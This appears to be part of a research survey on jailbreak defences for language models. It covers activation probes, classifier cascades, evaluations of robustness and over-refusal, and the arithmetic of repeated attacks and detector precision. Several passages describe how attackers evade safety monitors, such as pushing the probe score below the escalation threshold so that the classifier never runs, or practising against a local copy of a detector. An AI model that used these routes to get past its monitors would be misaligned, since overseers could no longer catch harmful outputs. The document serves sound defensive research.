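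Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. It made attacks harder but needed 50% more computation than the earlier system. A probe needs much less because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier.

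#### Training a probe to watch an answer

The probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and gives each token a logit $z_t$. A single odd token could trigger a false alarm, so training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces this window. It gives recent tokens more weight and requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

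The training labels create another problem. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. If training pushed every token of that exchange towards "harmful", the probe would learn to be suspicious of ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\big(y,\,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

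Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The parameter $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

Suppose a probe's smoothed logits at three positions in an exchange are −3, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.047 and 0.950, so the last position dominates.

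| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.26 | 0.09 |
| Harmless | 1.26 | 2.93 |

The softmax weights barely penalise the probe for treating the start of a harmful exchange as harmless, but penalise it heavily for one confident false alarm. Equal weights would penalise both errors equally. The softmax weights suit a live system, where a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

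Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers, none of whom had contributed training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beating one about a third of that size. Removing the smoothing or the softmax weighting made it less effective, as did reading fewer layers. Although the refusal rates on WildChat were equal, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

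#### The cascade

The final system, designed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade, in which a cheap detector checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

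The system sends exchanges that the probe flags to the classifier instead of refusing them at once, so the probe can raise many more false alarms than would be acceptable from a detector working alone. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

The table compares this system with its predecessors. Compute is relative to the version with separate prompt and answer classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

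| System | Compute (%) | Refusals on live traffic (%) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.050 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

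The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two systems without a probe refused slightly less often than the final one. These rates cover only one group of dangerous topics, so they are not comparable with over-refusal rates for most defences in the literature, which try to prevent a wider range of harms.

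The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. The attackers could only send prompts and read replies, but they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and could earn up to $35,000. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that made the system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the ranking of the systems by vulnerability rate is uncertain. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

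### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read a single middle layer, and only for the user's input, so they cannot catch an attack that becomes recognisable only in the answer.

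#### Long inputs

Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. The simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}h_j$$

Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and every other token scores −2. The average is 3 in a 20-token prompt, which the probe flags, but −1.9 in a 1,000-token prompt, so the same request passes. Gemini can read about a million tokens, so this dilution can be extreme.

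An attention probe uses learned weights to concentrate on the most relevant tokens. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving $y_j$, and then calculates a weighted average:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h}\frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}\,(v_h^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^{\top}y_j}}$$

Each head $h$ has a vector $q_h$ that determines which tokens matter and a vector $v_h$ that scores them. Every token still gets some weight, however, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax, which takes only the highest score for each head:

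$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h}\max_j\,(v_h^{\top}y_j)$$

Taking the maximum score prevents dilution, but a longer prompt gives harmless text more chances to produce one high score. The rolling attention probe is a compromise that calculates attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest. The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best.

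The table gives error rates in per cent. "Security questions" are short, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and "rewritten attacks" are requests that a language model disguised as stories.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 16.8 | 14.2 |
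| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 27.6 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 20.7 |

The rolling probe and AlphaEvolve's design largely solved the problem of long inputs without being trained on long examples. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked just as well but cost 22 times as much. These results may understate how well linear probes work, because the researchers had tuned their training software for larger probes. On a separate set of tests using Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe did much worse than logistic regression had in earlier work.

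The rolling probe still raised many false alarms by Anthropic's standards. It flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts, so refusing every flagged prompt would frustrate many programmers. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds, which accepts prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped.

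#### Tests against adaptive attackers

Better handling of long prompts did not make the probes robust to rewording, as the last column of the table shows. In another test, an attacking language model had ten turns at each of 100 requests. It could only send prompts, but after each turn it received feedback on whether it had evaded the detector and whether the answer was harmful. This feedback did not help, since ten independent first attempts would have succeeded more often. Automatically improving the attacker's instructions raised its single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training, so rewrites that made a request harmless did not inflate the rate.

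Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google DeepMind nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from prepared datasets, so they do not show how often the deployed probes flag legitimate users.

### When the attacker knows about the probe

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) showed that an attacker can optimise inputs against a known probe to evade it and still get harmful answers. Later work suggests that the risk depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

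An attacker with a copy of the detector can practise privately, so the developer learns nothing from the failed attempts. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested attackers who practised on a local substitute. With every detector set to a 1% false positive rate, the attacks evaded each existing method at least 79% of the time. Their method trains the model so that its activations move along a secret direction when an answer breaks the rules. An attacker without the secret key cannot reproduce this detector exactly. The evasion rate fell by more than half, though many attacks could still succeed.

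Seeing the probe's score can be enough to help an attacker. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, a 2026 study of probes that read the start of an answer, tested attackers who could choose among 21 candidates by their scores. On a Llama model, these attackers succeeded 30% of the time, and the probe caught 65% of their attempts. On Mistral, the probe detected none of the adaptive attacks. The probe also stopped every attack of one kind on Llama, but that result is misleading because it stopped every harmless answer in the same format too.

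A developer that hosts its model can keep the probe's weights and scores secret, so outsiders see only whether the probe blocked an answer. They can still learn from repeated attempts, but the developer can record those attempts, suspend accounts and retrain the probe. These measures do not protect a model whose weights can be downloaded.

A cascade makes an attack harder only if the first detector escalates the attack to the second. Suppose Anthropic's system escalated anything with a probe logit above −3 and refused anything with a combined logit above 0. If an attack scored −2 on the probe and 4 on the classifier, the combined logit would be 0.55 × −2 + 0.45 × 4 = 0.7, and the system would refuse. If the attacker lowered the probe's score to −4, the classifier would never run on the exchange. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to escalate attacks that look only slightly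 suspicious on the probe. This is possible because most false alarms at that stage use extra computing time but don't lead to a refusal.

A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less closely correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the smaller classifier. The probe uses the protected model's activations, while the classifier processes the text separately, so an attack that evades one may not evade the other. However, they measured this on jailbreaks people had already written, and an attacker who tunes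 prompts against the whole system would look for cases where both detectors fail.

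## Comparing the defences on robustness and over-refusal

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own defence and chose the attacks, the judge and the harmless prompts themselves. Comparing two defences requires running them under the same conditions and measuring both attack success and over-refusal. Few studies have done this, and none covers every kind of defence discussed here.

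### Results under shared conditions

The table below draws on four sets of tests. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen and colleagues) compares methods that retrain the model. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen and colleagues) compares steering with retraining and with ROSI, which uses a single vector to edit the weights permanently. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several steering methods. *SoK* compares 16 defences that work while the model runs, including JBShield.

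Each bold row describes a test and gives the results for the undefended models. The attack columns show average StrongREJECT scores in the first two groups and attack success rates in the other two. Lower is better in every column.

| Test and defence | Llama: attacks (%) | Llama: harmless requests refused (%) | Qwen: attacks (%) | Qwen: harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; seven attacks; StrongREJECT; OR-Bench** | 15.7 | 10.0 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
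| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4 | 10.2 | 21.5 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 29.9 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepRefusal | 6.7 | 32.3 | 9.0 | 18.1 |
| Target-free training | 4.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| **Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; six attacks; StrongREJECT; OR-Bench** | 14.9 | 7.4 | 33.3 | 4.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0 | 5.7 | 35.5 |
| Targeted LAT | 5.1 | 38.4 | 5.8 | 28.3 |
| ROSI | 6.0 | 31.4 | 7.8 | 31.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 24.4 | 4.5 | 25.5 |
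| Learned steering field | 4.0 | 16.6 | 4.5 | 23.3 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B; seven attacks; success rate; XSTest and OKTest** | 61.9 | 5.6 | 58.6 | 5.0 |
| Surgical | 24.3 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 4.8 |
| CAST | 36.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 | 4.4 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B; nine attacks; GPT-5-mini with manual checks; XSTest** | 34.0 | 8.0 | not reported | 2.4 |
| JBShield | 3.6 | 87.6 | not reported | 39.6 |
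| SafeProbing | 5.1 | 6.4 | not reported | 7.6 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4 | 22.0 | not reported | 4.8 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0 | 100 | not reported | 100 |

In the first two groups, the defences differ much more in over-refusal than in robustness. On Llama-3-8B, they all cut the attack score from about 15 to between 3.9 and 7.2, but their refusal rates on OR-Bench range from 16.6% to 49.0%. Circuit breakers had both the lowest attack score and the highest refusal rate on that model. On Mistral-7B, which is not in the table, the model with circuit breakers refused 83.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model.

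ReFAT and DeepRefusal performed almost identically on all three models. This is surprising because Xie and colleagues found that DeepRefusal nearly eliminated CodeAttack on Llama-3-8B. Here it only lowered the score of CodeChameleon, another code-based attack, from 22.3 to 19.1. Training that stops one code-based attack may therefore do little against another.

Target-free training and the learned steering field look best overall, but Chen and colleagues developed both and trained them on other OR-Bench prompts.

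#### The steering methods

Of the three steering methods in the third group, only AdaSteer worked on both models. Surgical and CAST left attack success on Qwen almost unchanged.

Dang and colleagues use these results as baselines for their own defence, TERM. It tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing and compares this with the spread on the prompt. If attention becomes more diffuse, TERM weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream. Dang and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time on Llama and 1.6% on Qwen, with over-refusal rates of 1.4% and 0.6%.

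That would make TERM better than AdaSteer on every measure, but the comparison may not be fair. The average results for AdaSteer and the undefended models match those in the original AdaSteer paper to the decimal place, so Dang and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the tests. The scoring also seems to have changed. In the AdaSteer comparison, the undefended models blocked no cipher attacks, but in Dang and colleagues' tests on nine other models, the undefended versions blocked 91% to 99% of them, including 95% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

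A small model that fails to decode a cipher may write something harmless, which some judges would count as a blocked attack. If TERM's results used this more generous scoring and AdaSteer's did not, part of TERM's lead comes from the difference in scoring. The table omits TERM for this reason.

#### JBShield's false alarms

In *SoK*, JBShield cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 34.0% to 3.6%, but the model then refused 87.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Zhang and colleagues had measured JBShield's false alarms mainly on instructions that do not sound dangerous. The 87.6% figure also includes partial refusals, and more careful calibration might lower it. Still, SafeProbing was nearly as robust in the same test, and the model it protected refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model.

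SoK also ranks the defences by a combined score for security, usefulness and speed. The undefended model comes second for Llama and third for Qwen, but the score measures security with plain unsafe requests from XSTest instead of jailbreaks, so this does not mean that defences are unnecessary. Self-Eval, the top-ranked defence for Llama, let through 17.8% of the jailbreaks in the separate attack test.

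### Why published scores cannot be ranked directly

Combining the four groups into a single ranking would be misleading. In the tests that Dang and colleagues list, GCG succeeded on 40% of requests against undefended Llama-3.1-8B, and cipher attacks succeeded on 100%. In SoK, GCG succeeded on 0% against the same undefended model and cipher attacks on 40%, so a defence could score better there just because the attacks were weaker.

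Reported results also differ because papers use different judges. A StrongREJECT average of 5 could mean that 5% of the answers were completely harmful or that 10% were half as harmful, whereas an attack success rate counts only the answers above a threshold. When Sheshadri and colleagues switched judges, PAIR's success rate on undefended Llama-3-8B changed by 45 percentage points. A difference that large could easily reverse the ranking of two defences tested by different groups.

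The same defence name can refer to quite different models. Undefended Mistral-7B has the same GCG and TAP scores in both comparisons by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that both used the same attack prompts and judge. But the version trained with LAT scored 8.3 against TAP in the steering comparison and 19.3 in the training comparison, and its refusal rates on OR-Bench also differed widely. The two LAT models most likely came from different training runs.

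How much a defence helps also depends on the model it protects. TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no defence was best in every situation, but that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. However, its main measure of usefulness was AlpacaEval, which consists of ordinary requests, so it is a weak test of over-refusal.

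#### The choice of harmless prompts

Testing a defence only on ordinary questions can miss a large increase in over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which write by refining many tokens at once. With two of the defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, the models refused less than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions on average, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points respectively.

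Several defences, including ReFAT and circuit breakers, use some XSTest prompts in training, so it is not fair to compare their refusal rates on XSTest with those of defences that don't.

The results for circuit breakers show how much the choice of test prompts matters. The Mistral model that Zou and colleagues trained refused 3.4% of WildChat requests, while the one in the steering comparison refused 83.3% of OR-Bench prompts. Some of the difference may come from the training runs, but OR-Bench prompts also sound dangerous, while most WildChat requests do not.

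#### Attack budget and access

Researchers also give attackers different numbers of attempts. Simko and colleagues allowed six per request in their embedding attack, and Shah and colleagues allowed 40. Both tests will usually give higher success rates than a test that allows only one attempt per request.

The attacker's access to the model can matter even more, as the attacks on circuit breakers through the input embeddings showed. Success rates for attacks with full access and for attacks that only send prompts measure different risks, so they do not belong in the same ranking.

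Finally, attacks differ in whether they adapt to the defence. In SoK, standard attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time on average against RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an adaptive attack on RPO succeeded 98% of the time. The two studies used different harmful requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Tests with human and adaptive attackers

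Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defences on Llama-3-8B in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Skilled people using only a chat window jailbroke Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests. Against representation rerouting, LAT and DERTA (a form of refusal training), their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into this gap, because the human attackers could use several turns and the automated attacks could not. Bullwinkel and colleagues later showed that an automated multi-turn attack also works well against rerouting.

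In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences it tested. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Circuit breakers are the only defence discussed in detail here that it covered. The paper cautions that its figures may not be comparable across defences, because each test followed the procedure in the defence's original paper.

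Neither study tested ReFAT, activation consistency training, AlphaSteer or RTV. Their absence says nothing about whether they would have done better.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A low attack success rate can give a false sense of security because an attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

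$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 64 |
| 100 | 87 |

To keep the chance below 10% over 50 attempts, a defence would have to hold the success rate of each attempt to about 0.2%.

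The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. Suppose an attack has a 2% success rate across 100 harmful requests. If every request has a 2% chance of working on each attempt, about 64 will have worked at least once after 50 attempts each. But if two requests always work and the other 98 never do, only two will have worked. Published averages usually do not distinguish between these cases, so a study should also report how many requests have worked at least once after 10, 50 or 100 attempts.

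An attacker who learns from failures may do better than the formula predicts, unless the developer hosts the model and limits the number of attempts.

### What false alarms mean when attacks are rare

Detectors face a different arithmetic problem, which is that almost all the prompts sent to a public service are legitimate. Even a low false positive rate can then produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, $R$ the detector's recall (the share of jailbreaks it catches) and $F$ its false positive rate. The share of its flags that are correct, known as its precision, is

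$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Derya and Sunar measured 81.1% recall for RTV at a false positive rate of 1%. If a service received 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were jailbreaks like those in that test, RTV would catch 811 of the jailbreaks. It would also flag 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate prompts, so only about 7.5% of its 10,801 flags would be correct.

The next table repeats the calculation for two other false positive rates. RTV caught all of these jailbreaks at 5%. Derya and Sunar did not measure recall at 0.1%. A stricter threshold cannot catch more than the 811 caught at 1%, so the last row gives upper limits.

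| False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught | Legitimate prompts flagged | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 811 | 9,990 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | at most 811 | 999 | at most 44.8 |

Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 5% increases the false alarms from 999 to 49,950. Raising it from 1% to 5% catches another 189 jailbreaks but flags another 39,960 legitimate prompts, or about 211 for each extra jailbreak. At 5%, RTV caught only 58% of the PAIR prompts, and at that recall only 1.1% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

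These percentages also depend on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million prompts were jailbreaks instead of 1,000, precision at a 1% false positive rate would rise from 7.5% to 45%, although the detector would be no better. A developer therefore cannot work out a detector's precision in deployment from a test set in which half the prompts are attacks.

Whether a 5% false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. If the service refuses them, it turns away one legitimate prompt in 20. If it sends them to a second detector, as Anthropic's cascade does, the main drawback is extra computation.

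Testing a detector that refuses prompts on its own takes many more harmless prompts than most studies use. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 200 harmless prompts in the RTV test would produce 0.2 false alarms on average. Researchers would need about 10,000 prompts to expect ten false alarms.
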